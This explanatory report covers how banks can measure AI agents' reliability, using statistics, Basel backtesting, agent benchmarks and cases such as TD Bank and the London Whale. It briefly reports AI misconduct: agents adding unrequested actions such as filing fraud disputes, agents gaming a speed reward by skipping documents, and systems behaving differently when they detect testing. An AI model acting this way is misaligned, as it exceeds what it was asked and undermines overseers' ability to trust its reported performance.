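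A success rate is good evidence of how an agent will perform next month if the bank can see the outcomes and next month's cases will be like last month's. An agent that matches incoming payments to unpaid invoices nearly meets both conditions. When it makes a mistake, a customer soon complains about a reminder for a bill they have already paid, and the invoices change little from month to month. If the agent made 100 mistakes in 10,000 matches last month, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate is about 0.8% to 1.2%, so the bank can plan for an average of 80 to 120 mistakes a month at the same volume.

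The hypothetical alert agent's performance is harder to measure because the bank rarely sees the outcomes and relies on investigators to redo a sample of alerts. If they redo 500 and find five mistakes, the estimated error rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 2.3%, or about 30 to 230 mistakes a month.

Investigators make mistakes too. If they and the agent each get 1% of the 500 alerts wrong, they will disagree on about ten. A bank that counted every disagreement against the agent would report an error rate of 2% instead of 1%. It should have somebody senior settle the disagreements, which takes little time when there are only ten.

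### What a clean record proves

Suppose a bank checks n cases and finds no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

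With a higher failure rate than this, the bank would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing a clean record. For the alert agent, the limits are:

| Cases checked, all correct | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a month the result still allows | Time to check, at 20 minutes a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 100 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 10,000 hours |

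Even if a bank checks 300 alerts and finds no mistakes, the agent could still be making 100 mistakes a month. To show that the agent fails less than once in 10,000 alerts, the bank would have to redo three months of alerts, which would take one person more than five years. Industries with far stricter reliability targets can't show they meet them by counting cases alone.

A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. With one failure in 300 cases, the limit is 1.6%, and the bank needs about 474 cases in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%. The developers will be tempted to fix the fault and restart the count, which is legitimate if the fix works. But an agent that still fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through any batch of 300 without a failure, and about a 50% chance of doing so at least once in 14 rounds of fixing and retesting. The bank should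 therefore keep the results of every batch, including those with failures.

Signal65, a commercial testing firm, reported in September 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 had completed all 160 of the "governed-data" jobs in its test. By the 3/n rule, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.9%. The model failed four of the other 120 jobs, so a bank that quoted only the 160 would be choosing the favorable part of the results after seeing them.

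### Cases that fail together

The 3/n rule assumes that cases are independent, meaning that a mistake on one doesn't make a mistake on another more likely. Alerts often aren't independent. For example, 100 of them may concern people paid through the same payroll company, and if the agent misreads how that company labels its payments, it may get many of those alerts wrong.

Statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect:

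design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases in each group, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two cases in the same group. ρ is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if the two cases always succeed or fail together. Suppose the bank's 10,000 alerts fall into 100 groups of 100, with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, so the 10,000 alerts carry about as much information as 10,000 / 10.9, or 917, independent ones.

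If the bank found 100 mistakes in those 10,000 alerts, its confidence interval would widen from 80–120 mistakes a month to about 36–164. If it found none, the upper limit would rise from three mistakes a month to about 33.

More alerts from the same groups would hardly help. With 200 alerts from each of the 100 groups, the bank would have 20,000 alerts, equivalent to 957 independent ones. At this correlation, adding more alerts from those groups could never raise the equivalent above 1,000. With 100 alerts from each of 200 groups, the bank would also have 20,000 alerts, but they would be equivalent to 1,835 independent ones. The bank should therefore spread its checks over as many kinds of customer and transaction as it can.

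Nobody knows the right groups in advance. Mistakes might cluster among alerts that share a payroll company, a language or a rule in the monitoring software. With only a handful of known mistakes, the bank can't estimate ρ with any precision, but it can try several plausible groupings and report the widest interval.

### How supervisors already count errors

Since the 1990s, supervisors have judged banks' trading models by counting their errors. Each day, a bank estimates how much it could lose on its trades by the next day. If its model puts the 99% value-at-risk at $10 million, the bank should lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in 100. A lower estimate lets the bank hold less capital, so supervisors need a way to catch models that underestimate losses.

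The method is backtesting. The Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, set it out in its 1996 paper *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"*. The bank counts its exceptions, the days on which it lost more than the model estimated, over about 250 trading days. An accurate model should have 2.5 on average. The Committee sorted the results into green, yellow (now called amber) and red zones, and the bank's capital requirement rises with the number of exceptions.

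The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* contains the current version, including the probabilities the zones are based on. The last two columns here add up those probabilities by zone.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier | Chance if the model is accurate (1% exceptions) | Chance if exceptions are twice as common (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89% | 44% |
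| Yellow (amber) | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 11% | 53% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3% |

A model with twice the stated exception rate therefore has a 44% chance of landing in the green zone. A binomial calculation confirms this. At a 2% rate, the chances of zero, one, two, three and four exceptions in 250 days are 0.6%, 3.3%, 8.3%, 14.0% and 17.7%, which add up to 43.9%.

The Committee knew the test was weak. It chose three zones because no single threshold would pass nearly all the accurate models and fail nearly all the inaccurate ones. It also argued that a clear but imperfect test was better than relying on judgement alone. That seems right, since a bank in the yellow zone at least has to explain itself. But the precedent also shows that a supervisor can conclude little from a good year.

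The same approach would work for the alert agent. If the bank claims a 1% error rate and investigators redo 500 alerts, the Committee's rule for setting the zones would put an agent with up to eight mistakes in the green zone. An agent with an actual error rate of 2% would still land there about a third of the time. Redoing 2,000 alerts would cut that chance to about 2%, but would take 667 hours.

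Banks could also borrow some of the detailed rules in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, which requires a bank to document and explain every exception and counts a day with missing data as an exception. An alert with a missing log should likewise count as a mistake, because otherwise the bank could improve its agent's score by losing records.

The Committee also makes banks count exceptions in two ways and use the higher count. One count uses the day's actual profit or loss, and the other uses what the bank would have made or lost had it left its positions unchanged. Fees and trades made during the day can hide a bad model's faults, just as a good analyst's corrections can hide a bad agent's. The bank should therefore score the agent's own recommendations separately from the decisions that follow an analyst's review.

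Backtesting relies on independence too, because the Committee's probabilities assume that an exception on Monday doesn't make one on Tuesday more likely. Backtesting also counts a loss of $11 million and a loss of $500 million as one exception each, so it is a poor guide to rare large losses.

### Whether the agent succeeds every time

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so an agent that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt. If it has a 95% chance of success on each run, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. The same arithmetic applies to a job with eight steps that must all succeed. Researchers use pass^k for the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of k runs, so here pass^1 is 95% and pass^8 is about 66%.

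The 66% figure holds only if every task is equally hard for the agent. Suppose instead that an agent always completes the same 95 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other five. Its average and its pass^8 are then both 95%. This agent is easier to manage because the bank can find out which tasks it fails and give them to a person.

The alert agent's 1% error rate could likewise come from two very different patterns of error. If every alert has a 1% chance of going wrong, the bank can run the agent twice on each alert. The two runs will disagree on about 198 alerts a month, which a person can then examine, and both will be wrong on only about one. But if the agent always gets the same 100 alerts wrong, the two runs will always agree and the bank will catch none of the errors. Running the agent several times on a few hundred alerts would show which case is closer to the truth. This test needs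 no investigator, because the bank can see that two answers differ without knowing the right one.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They gave each agent every task five times, reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some tool calls fail. They asked each agent how confident it was. They calculated twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety from the results.

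Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so the score means little without the success rate.

Over the 24 months, success rates rose much more than reliability did. Agents that could complete a task often failed it on another run. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions.

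Newer models were also better calibrated, meaning that when they reported 80% confidence, they were right closer to 80% of the time. They were not consistently better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, which a bank's agent must do if it is to pass doubtful alerts to a person. If the alert agent was right 99% of the time and reported 99% confidence on every alert, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help the bank choose which alerts to check.

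Rabanser and colleagues point out that current agents are far from perfect, so better models have not yet made it unnecessary to measure reliability separately. They accept that a perfect agent would not need the separate measurement, since an agent that is always right is also consistent. Although they use twelve measures, their evidence comes from only two benchmarks, and they tried only one software set-up on each. One benchmark had only 26 usable tasks after other researchers found errors in 24 of the original 50. Developers have since released stronger models.

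### What agents score on banking tasks

τ-Banking, which Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) introduced in *τ-Knowledge*, is the public test that most closely resembles a bank's customer service. An AI plays a customer of an invented bank, and the agent has to search 698 documents for the bank's rules and some of the tools it needs. In one task, a customer has lost a wallet and asks the agent to freeze a card, but the bank's rules require the agent to cancel it. The average task involves about 19 documents and nine or ten tool calls. The agent passes only if the bank's database ends up in the correct state.

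In March 2026, the best agent passed 25.5% of the 97 tasks on a single try. Even when agents received the right documents at the start, the best result was only 39.7%, so agents often misapplied rules they had been given.

Scores have risen quickly since. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026), an update from the benchmark's developer, put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 37.4%. At the start of December, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* ranked Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. The testers used different settings, so the models may not account for all of the improvement. The order of the top three means very little, because with 97 tasks the margin of error on a score near 50% is about ten percentage points either way, assuming the tasks represent a bank's work in general.

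Sierra's figures for repeated runs are more informative. GPT-5.5 had a success rate of 37.4% (pass^1) and passed 20.6% of the tasks four times out of four (pass^4). If every task had been equally hard, its pass^4 would have been only 2%, so the agent must have been dependable on some tasks and inconsistent or unsuccessful on others. The older GPT-5.2 had a pass^1 of 25.5% and a pass^4 of 9.3%, a ratio of 36%, compared with 55% for GPT-5.5. On this benchmark, reliability improved faster than the success rate, which is more encouraging than what Rabanser and colleagues found. But this compares only two models, and Sierra sells customer-service agents.

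Agents score at similar levels on other financial work. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that in June Claude Fable 5 completed 47.7% of the investment-banking tasks in APEX-Agents, Mercor's benchmark of professional tasks. Across all the professions in the benchmark, it scored 45.0% (±4.1 points) and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 49.6% (±3.9 points). The margins, which Mercor publishes, overlap.

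Benchmark developers choose hard tasks because easy ones don't separate good models from bad ones, so these scores don't mean that a bank's agents would fail half the time. Leading models regularly pass more than 80% of the tasks on older versions of the same kind of test, which cover airlines, shops and telephone companies. A benchmark can help a bank choose which models to try and which errors to test for in its own agent. Sierra, for instance, found that many agents carry out the right actions and then add others that nobody asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute while replacing a card.

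### Why a benchmark score does not carry over

A benchmark tests a model with instructions, tools, documents and permissions that differ from the bank's own. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of agents that learn from feedback, notes that most organisations rely on internal knowledge that was not in the model's training data. An agent that handles the consistent rules of a fictional bank may do worse with a real bank's manuals, where documents written ten years apart may contradict each other.

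An agent's performance may depend even on which company hosts its model. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* results compare the same models on different hosts, using the same tasks and grading. OpenRouter uses such results to decide where to send its customers' requests. It earns money from routing these requests, so it benefits if the differences look important, but a bank can easily run the comparison itself before it changes hosts.

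A score may also be too high because the agent has seen the answers. The Princeton researchers who run the *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard removed one agent's results after finding examples from the test in the agent's set-up files. A bank can make the same mistake with its own data. If it tests the alert agent on last year's alerts, it must first remove the notes that investigators added later, or the agent can find the answer in the customer's file.

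A supplier's test results can still reduce how much evidence a bank has to produce itself, according to Hsu and colleagues. They want each result to come with a statement of how closely the test matched the real setting, including its data, permissions and response times. Results from realistic tests are hard to compare between banks. If one bank's agent for handling alerts scores 99% and another's scores 97%, the second bank may just have harder alerts.

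### Why floors are separate from averages

Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 monthly alerts deserve an investigation. An agent that recommended closing every alert would have the same 1% error rate as the alert agent, but it would be worthless because it would miss every suspicious customer.

A bank can guard against this with floors, which are minimum conditions that the agent must meet however good its average is. For example, it might require the agent to escalate at least 95% of the alerts that deserve it. The agent that closes everything would escalate none. Hsu and colleagues suggest other floors for an agent of this kind. It must never try to close a case, file a report or contact a customer, and it must not make up facts in its written reasoning. It must also reliably recognise cases outside its scope and handle customer data properly. In their scheme, an agent that fails a critical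 floor gets no Profile.

An average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. An agent that scores 98 for consistency, 97 for robustness, 97 for predictability and 60 for safety averages 88, the same as an agent that scores 88 on all four. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score for this reason.

Their separate safety score still has some of the same problem. They multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a serious one has a severity of 1, so an agent with minor violations in 4% of its tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as an agent with serious violations in 1%. Most banks would much rather an agent send four rude emails than send one customer's account details to a stranger. In the airline test, the most common violation was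 a wrong charge or refund, which a bank would want to count separately.

A test can show that an agent meets a floor only if it covers enough cases. If the bank checks 300 of the alert agent's explanations against the customers' files and finds no made-up facts, then by the 3/n rule up to 1% of explanations, or 100 a month, could still contain them. The bank should therefore set each floor as a number, such as "fewer than one made-up fact in 1,000 explanations", and check enough cases to support it. For that floor, it would need to check about 3,000 explanations and find no failures.

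Some floors don't need to depend on statistics. For example, if the agent's credentials don't let it close a case, the bank only has to test that the block works. Credentials can't stop the agent from making up facts, however. It makes sense to enforce as many floors as possible in software and spend the investigators' time on the rest.

### Comparing the agent with people

The bank should measure how often its analysts make mistakes, because they are the alternative to the agent. If analysts get 3% of alerts wrong, an agent that gets 1% wrong could be a considerable improvement, and rejecting it because it is imperfect would leave the bank with more errors.

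The comparison is fair only if both work on the same cases. Suppose the bank gives the agent mostly simple alerts and leaves the difficult ones to analysts:

| | Error rate on simple alerts | Error rate on difficult alerts | Share of its alerts that are difficult | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.8% | 10% | 2% | 1.0% |
| Analysts | 0.5% | 8% | 30% | 2.8% |

In this invented case, the agent is worse than the analysts at both kinds of alert, yet its overall error rate is about a third of theirs. A manager who looked only at the last column might give it the difficult alerts as well.

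The bank also has to assign the same cost to a mistake whether the agent or an analyst makes it. Suppose a needless escalation costs $100 of an investigator's time, and the bank puts the cost of missing a launderer at $20,000. If the agent makes 60 needless escalations and misses 40 launderers, its 100 mistakes cost $806,000. If analysts make 140 needless escalations and miss ten launderers, their 150 mistakes cost $214,000. The agent makes a third fewer mistakes, but they cost almost four times as much in total. The $20,000 is the least reliable number here, since much of the harm falls on the victims of crime rather than the bank. The bank should therefore check whether the agent's mistakes still cost more than the analysts' if it uses $2,000 or $200,000 instead.

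If analysts work through 500 alerts a month without the agent's help to stay in practice, the bank can use the same alerts to compare the agent with the analysts fairly, provided that the senior investigator who settles the disagreements doesn't know which answer came from whom. Suppose the agent was right in 12 of the disagreements and the analysts in five. This doesn't clearly show that the agent is better, because if the two were equally good, chance would still produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven. The comparison also can't find alerts that both got wrong, so the senior investigator should redo some of the alerts on which they agreed.

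## How risk can build up while results look good

An AI agent's success rate can stay high while the bank's potential losses grow. Such hidden risk long predates AI, and most of the evidence for it comes from investment funds, trading desks and anti-money-laundering departments whose reports looked good until shortly before their problems became known. Agents could make hidden risk worse because they can repeat a bad decision thousands of times before anyone checks.

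### Small gains and rare large losses

Suppose a bank has its clerks telephone any supplier whose account number has changed, and each call costs $20 of a clerk's time. The payment agent learns to skip the call. In this invented case, one change in 1,000 is the work of a fraudster and costs the bank $40,000, or 2,000 times the saving. The average result per payment is:

0.999 × $20 − 0.001 × $40,000 ≈ −$20

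The bank loses an average of about $20 each time the agent skips a call. But the chance of 500 payments in a row without a fraud is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%. A manager who checked after 500 payments would therefore probably see no fraud and a saving of $10,000.

Skipping the call saves money overall only if fewer than one change in 2,001 is fraudulent. By the 3/n rule, the bank would need about 6,000 payments without a fraud to show that. To calculate that number, the bank has to know how much a fraud costs, which the success rate doesn't include.

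Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, invented a fund called Capital Decimation Partners to show how good such a strategy can look. The fund only sold put options, contracts that pay the buyer if the market falls below a set level, in this case about 7% below the current one. It was in effect selling insurance against a crash, so it collected premiums in most months but would have had to pay out enormous sums in a bad enough one. Using real market prices from 1992 to 1999, Lo calculated that the fund would have returned 2,721%, compared with 367% for the S&P 500 index of large US companies. It would have lost money in only six of the 96 months, while the index fell in 36.

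The record even includes a warning in the fund's losses of 18.3% in August 1998 and 16.2% in September, after Russia defaulted on its debt. The fund then gained 27.0% and 22.8% in the next two months and finished the year up 87.3%, so an investor who looked only at annual returns would have thought 1998 was a very good year.

Foster and Young (2007) proved in *The Hedge Fund Game* that a manager with no skill can produce such a record. In their example, a manager named Oz raises $100 million and sells options that pay out if an event with a 10% probability occurs during the year. The fund grows by about 15.5% if the event doesn't occur, and investors lose almost everything if it does. Oz has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of getting through five years without a crash, and can expect to earn more than $19 million in fees over that time.

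In general, an unskilled manager can use fair bets to multiply the fund by any factor x, relative to an ordinary investment, with probability 1/x. To double it, for example, the manager takes a bet that wins half the time and otherwise loses everything. Five good years for Oz multiply the fund by 1.69, so the probability of getting them is 1/1.69, or 59%. If the fund later crashes, the investors bear the loss, while the manager still keeps the fees from the good years.

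In *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, Foster and Young (2010) concluded that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones by their past returns alone. Delaying bonuses or taking them back doesn't solve the problem unless investors can also see the manager's positions and strategy.

The proof doesn't apply directly to AI agents, because it assumes a market where the manager can sell exactly the right bet, and a payments department has no such market. But the department's head may earn a bonus for the $20 savings and move to another job before the first $40,000 fraud.

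To find this kind of risk, the bank has to ask how large a single failure could be and what would cause it. Watching the agent's actions may not be enough. Lo's second invented fund held only shares and cash, but it traded them in a pattern that reproduced the risk of having sold a put option, so an investor could have seen every position and still missed the risk. Waiting for more data is impractical when the event is rare. Lo calculated that if a disaster has a 5% chance each year, it would take 475 years of data to estimate that chance with a standard error of one percentage point.

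### Mistakes that nobody reports

When the alert agent recommends closing the alert on a money launderer and the analyst agrees, nobody complains, because the launderer has no reason to and the victims don't know which bank handled the money. A bank that counts only the mistakes it hears about will therefore count mostly needless escalations.

Reinvestigating a random sample of closed alerts finds some that were wrongly closed, but slowly. If a bank closes 9,000 alerts in a month and 40 of them involve launderers, reinvestigating a sample of 450 takes 150 hours and finds two of the 40 on average.

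The bank can do better if it knows where mistakes are likely. Say 900 of the closed alerts involve large cash deposits, and these contain 30 of the 40 launderers. If investigators redo 300 of the 900 and 150 of the other 8,100, they will find about ten launderers in the same 150 hours. To estimate the monthly total, the bank must count each launderer found in the cash group as three and each one found in the rest as 54. The sample from the rest will usually contain no launderers, but the bank should keep taking it because it could reveal a kind of laundering that nobody has thought of.

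Even a perfect agent can't catch a launderer whose transactions never raise an alert. Banks look for such transactions with below-threshold testing. If the monitoring software flags cash deposits above $9,000, investigators examine a sample of deposits between, say, $8,000 and $9,000. If many are suspicious, the bank lowers the threshold.

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the US, shows what can happen without such tests. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank accepted as accurate, TD's software did not monitor 92% of transactions by number, or 74% by value, between January 2018 and April 2024. These 14.6 billion transactions were worth $18.3 trillion. The bank left out all domestic electronic transfers of the kind used to pay wages and bills, and most cheques. The Department of Justice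 says three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. TD agreed to pay $1.8 billion in the criminal case, and FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, imposed a $1.3 billion penalty.

From 2018 to 2022, TD tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 monitoring rules, although it knew about below-threshold testing. After another US bank got into trouble in 2018, partly for having stopped such testing, a senior TD compliance executive assured a committee that TD did "a lot of analysis" below each threshold.

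Some of TD's internal reports improved during this period. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes a status report on the queue of alerts waiting for investigators. The status was "red" from 2016 to 2019 and became "green" in 2020, after the bank hired staff and paid overtime. But the colour depended only on alerts that the software had raised, and the software was ignoring trillions of dollars of transactions a year. (TD admitted the facts in its plea agreements, but neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's other findings.)

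Many of the unmonitored transactions were low-risk, so the 92% doesn't measure the share of laundering that TD missed. US law requires a bank to monitor according to risk, so a bank doesn't have to check every wage payment. TD is an imperfect example of hidden risk, because its employees saw the gap and repeatedly proposed closing it, but their managers turned them down, often to save money. When an agent does the work, fewer employees may be close enough to it to notice a gap.

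### Losses that arrive years later

A bank that lets an agent approve loans will not know for years how good the agent's decisions were. Suppose that 1% of the agent's loans default in their first year, 3% in their second and 6% in their third, so one loan in ten eventually defaults. The bank likes the early results and doubles its lending each year, then stops after the third.

| Year | New loans | Defaults that year | Loans made in the past three years | Default rate |
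|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 50 | 3,000 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 4,000 | 160 | 7,000 | 2.3% |
| 4 | 0 | 240 | 6,000 | 4.0% |
| 5 | 0 | 240 | 4,000 | 6.0% |

These invented loans are equally bad in every year. The default rate looks low at first because most of the loans are new, and it climbs as the bank stops adding new ones. If the bank had lent steadily to 1,000 people a year, the rate in year 3 would have been 3.3%. Fast growth therefore makes a bad lender look better, and those apparently good results encourage it to keep growing.

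Lenders get around this by comparing loans of the same age. If 0.5% of the loans that people approved had defaulted within 12 months, the bank would expect 20 defaults among the agent's 4,000 loans from year 3. It would see 40, which would almost never happen by chance, so it would know there was a problem two years before the last of those loans came due. The bank has to record which version of the agent approved each loan, or it won't know whether the bad version is still running.

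Money-laundering cases can take more than a year to surface. In 2021, a group that claimed to deal in jewellery opened accounts for shell companies at TD. The bank filed no suspicious-activity report about the group until law enforcement pointed it out 13 months later. By then the group had moved nearly $120 million. If an AI agent had closed alerts on those accounts, its record would have shown no mistakes for a year.

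### Permitted actions that do harm together

Two agents can together pay a fraudster even if each stays within its limits, for example when one updates a supplier's account number and the other sends the money. Thousands of decisions that all follow the same reasonable rule can also cause harm.

Three researchers at Santander's AI laboratory simulated this. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, had 200 software components assess loan applicants from two groups. Both groups were equally creditworthy, but one had short credit histories, so the components' estimates for it were less certain. Each component scored applicants cautiously:

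score = estimated creditworthiness − caution × uncertainty

The uncertainty was 0.65 for people with short histories and 0.30 for the others. With caution set at 0.3, people with short histories lost about 0.20 points and the others lost 0.09. With caution set at 1, they lost 0.65 and 0.30, so more caution widened the gap between equally good borrowers.

A fairness check tested whether each component treated applicants with equal scores equally, and every component passed every time. But the components grew more cautious in response to shared information about losses, and the gap in approval rates between two groups of applicants rose from 5 to 41 percentage points. A monitor that tracked the components' combined results and could restrict the most cautious ones kept the gap at 5.2 points.

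The researchers built the growing caution into the simulation and gave the monitor perfect information about the gap, so the results are weak evidence about real lending. The simulation does prove, as a matter of logic, that a bank can't infer that its overall results are fair from checking that each part is fair, so it has to measure approval rates across the whole process.

They also tested a monitor that compares an agent's mix of decisions with the expected mix. It raised the alarm a median of 65 steps before an obvious violation, while a monitor that counted only forbidden actions gave 12 steps' warning. This result also depended on the test's design, because they made harmless decisions shift first. For the alert agent, such a monitor might detect that the share of cash-business alerts it closed had risen from 85% to 95%. It would not detect a change if the agent began closing alerts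 on launderers and escalating the same number of alerts on innocent customers of the same kind.

Harmful combinations can also develop slowly. Galletti (2026) warns in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an agent can create a weakness by doing something unexpected in pursuit of its goal, and that the problems can compound while it keeps working. For example, an agent might successfully finish a task by opening a temporary connection between two databases, but the connection may still be there a year later.

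### One fault in many agents

Suppose a bank runs 50 agents on the same underlying model. Each year, each agent has a 1% chance of a serious fault of its own, such as a wrong instruction, and the model has a 1% chance of a fault that affects all 50. Each kind of fault affects an average of 0.5 agents a year. But the agents' own faults will almost never affect more than three agents in the same year, while a model fault affects all 50 at once. The bank also has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a model fault.

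In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) show mathematically that when agents share a model, adding more agents doesn't dilute a fault in it. The same holds across banks that share a model, so an error that one bank could absorb might hit many of them on the same day. Nagaraj and Lee work at the Federal Reserve but wrote in a personal capacity.

Past results can hide the connection almost completely. In an example from Lo, two funds have nothing in common except a shock that occurs one time in 1,000 and has ten times the variance of their ordinary fluctuations. The correlation between the funds is less than 0.01 over all periods but about 0.91 when the shock occurs. A bank that compared two agents' errors in ordinary months could likewise wrongly conclude that the agents fail independently.

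Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring can't remove this risk and that banks need to limit their dependence on any one model beforehand. Their argument partly assumes that no review can intercept an irreversible action. That assumption is too strong for some agent actions, since a bank that holds large payments for an hour can still cancel them during that hour. Nagaraj and Lee also describe their numbers as illustrative, so a bank can't use them to determine how much dependence is too much.

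If the bank split its 50 agents between two models with independent faults, the yearly chance of losing all 50 would fall from 1% to 0.01%, but the chance of losing at least 25 would rise from 1% to about 2%. The bank would also have to test two models, and their faults might not be independent.

A supplier can introduce a shared fault without breaking anything. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, describe a trading strategy that depends on a supplier's language model. If the supplier upgrades the model, the strategy's returns can change without triggering an alert, because the data feed, the model and the trading software all still work. In their simulation of crowding, in which traders hold similar positions, the risk of two agents losing value together rose from 39.2% to 79.3%. The data were synthetic, so these percentages don't describe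 any actual market.

A bank can at least keep a list of which agents use which model version and run the same test cases on all of them after every update. If 30 agents start failing the same case, they share a fault.

### When people work to improve the measure

A measure becomes less trustworthy once people choose or train an agent to score well on it. Suppose a bank tests five versions of the alert agent on 500 alerts each, and every version has a true error rate of 1%. Each version makes five mistakes on average, but the best of the five makes about 2.6 on average. The bank will pick that version and believe its error rate is about 0.5%. Lo warns investors about the same effect: the best of 30 funds with no skill will appear very skilled. The bank can correct the mistake with little extra work by testing the chosen version again on new alerts.

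Managers can also improve a measure by doing less of the work. TD's staff wanted fewer false positives (alerts about innocent customers). For transactions involving high-risk countries, executives approved only threshold changes that would reduce false positives or have no effect. The bank also removed at least nine monitoring rules and added none. The changes saved investigators' time, and the Department of Justice concluded that the bank had put those savings ahead of finding suspicious activity.

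An AI agent can learn to do the same if its training rewards the wrong thing. An agent rewarded for closing alerts quickly may learn to stop reading before it reaches the awkward documents. Aldridge and Krawciw therefore want firms to review the reward used to train an agent as carefully as any other risk policy. Some AI systems also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so a bank should compare test results with the agent's behavior in ordinary use.

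JPMorgan Chase's "London Whale" losses in 2012 show how changing the measure can make a growing risk look smaller. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, traded huge amounts of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. In the first three months of 2012, the office increased the portfolio's net size from $51 billion to $157 billion. The bank eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

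In January the office was over its limit for value-at-risk, the same kind of loss estimate that supervisors backtest. At the end of the month it switched to a new model, and its reported value-at-risk fell from $132 million to $66 million. This put it within its limit, and it went on trading. The new model ran on spreadsheets into which an employee copied data by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the volatility it calculated. In May the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

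Other measures had pointed to trouble. A US Senate investigation found that the office breached its risk limits more than 330 times in four months. One estimate in early March put the portfolio's possible loss over a year at $6.3 billion, and a risk manager dismissed it as "garbage". The firms on the other side of the trades valued the same contracts differently from JPMorgan, and the disputed amounts reached $690 million.

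When a new model halves the reported risk in the same month that a department exceeds its limit, the bank needs evidence beyond the department's word. The office's staff argued that the old model overstated the risk, and banks sometimes have good reasons to change a measure, but the bank could have calculated the risk with both models for several months and made the department explain the difference. The same precaution would suit the alert agent, because its error rate could fall from 1% to 0.5% without any change in its recommendations if its owner stopped counting "matters of judgement" as mistakes.

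### Staff who can no longer take over

An agent that works well reduces the bank's ability to manage without it. If a fifth of the 21 staff whose work the alert agent does leave each year and the bank doesn't replace them, about 11 will remain after three years. If the bank then had to switch the agent off, they could review about 5,300 of the 10,000 monthly alerts at 20 minutes each. If they were out of practice and needed 30 minutes, they could review about 3,500, and the queue would grow by about 6,500 a month.

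The agent's results don't reveal this decline in staff skills, because those skills matter only when the agent fails or somebody has to judge its work. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues point out that a credit analyst who hasn't exercised judgement for years can't meaningfully review a credit agent. The loss of skill would add to habituation, which already worries bank leaders, according to *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026).

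Hiring replacements in a hurry may not work. TD had more than 70,000 overdue alerts in 2018 and brought in contractors to help. According to FinCEN, employees complained that the contractors' work was "sub-par, shoddy, and incompetent" and created more confusion.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues recommend measuring reviewers' skill before deploying the agent, then testing them regularly on realistic cases and requiring a minimum amount of practice. The bank could also switch the alert agent off for one day each quarter and check how many of that day's 500 alerts its staff can finish, and how accurately. If they can finish only 200, it is better for the bank to learn this on a planned day.

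### Signals that work better than a success rate

Several other measurements can reveal hidden risk earlier than the success rate does. Each has a cost, and most of them can also mislead.

| Signal | What the bank would look at | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | How much money the agent has sent this month to accounts that changed recently | Cheap, but large exposure can be perfectly safe |
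| Reversals | How many closed alerts somebody later reopened | Cheap, but low if nobody looks |
| Near misses | How many wrong payments a limit stopped | People may stop reporting them if the bank punishes those involved |
| Independent re-performance | What investigators decide when they redo a case without seeing the agent's answer | About 20 minutes per alert |
| Reconciliation | Whether the number of transactions processed matches the number screened | Needs records from two separate systems |
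| Stress tests | What the agent does with a forged invoice, a sudden tenfold volume or a failed database | Covers only what somebody thought of |

Exposure matters because an agent's mistakes can become more expensive even if its error rate stays the same. If one payment in 1,000 goes to the wrong person and the bank raises the typical payment from $4,000 to $40,000, the expected loss rises tenfold.

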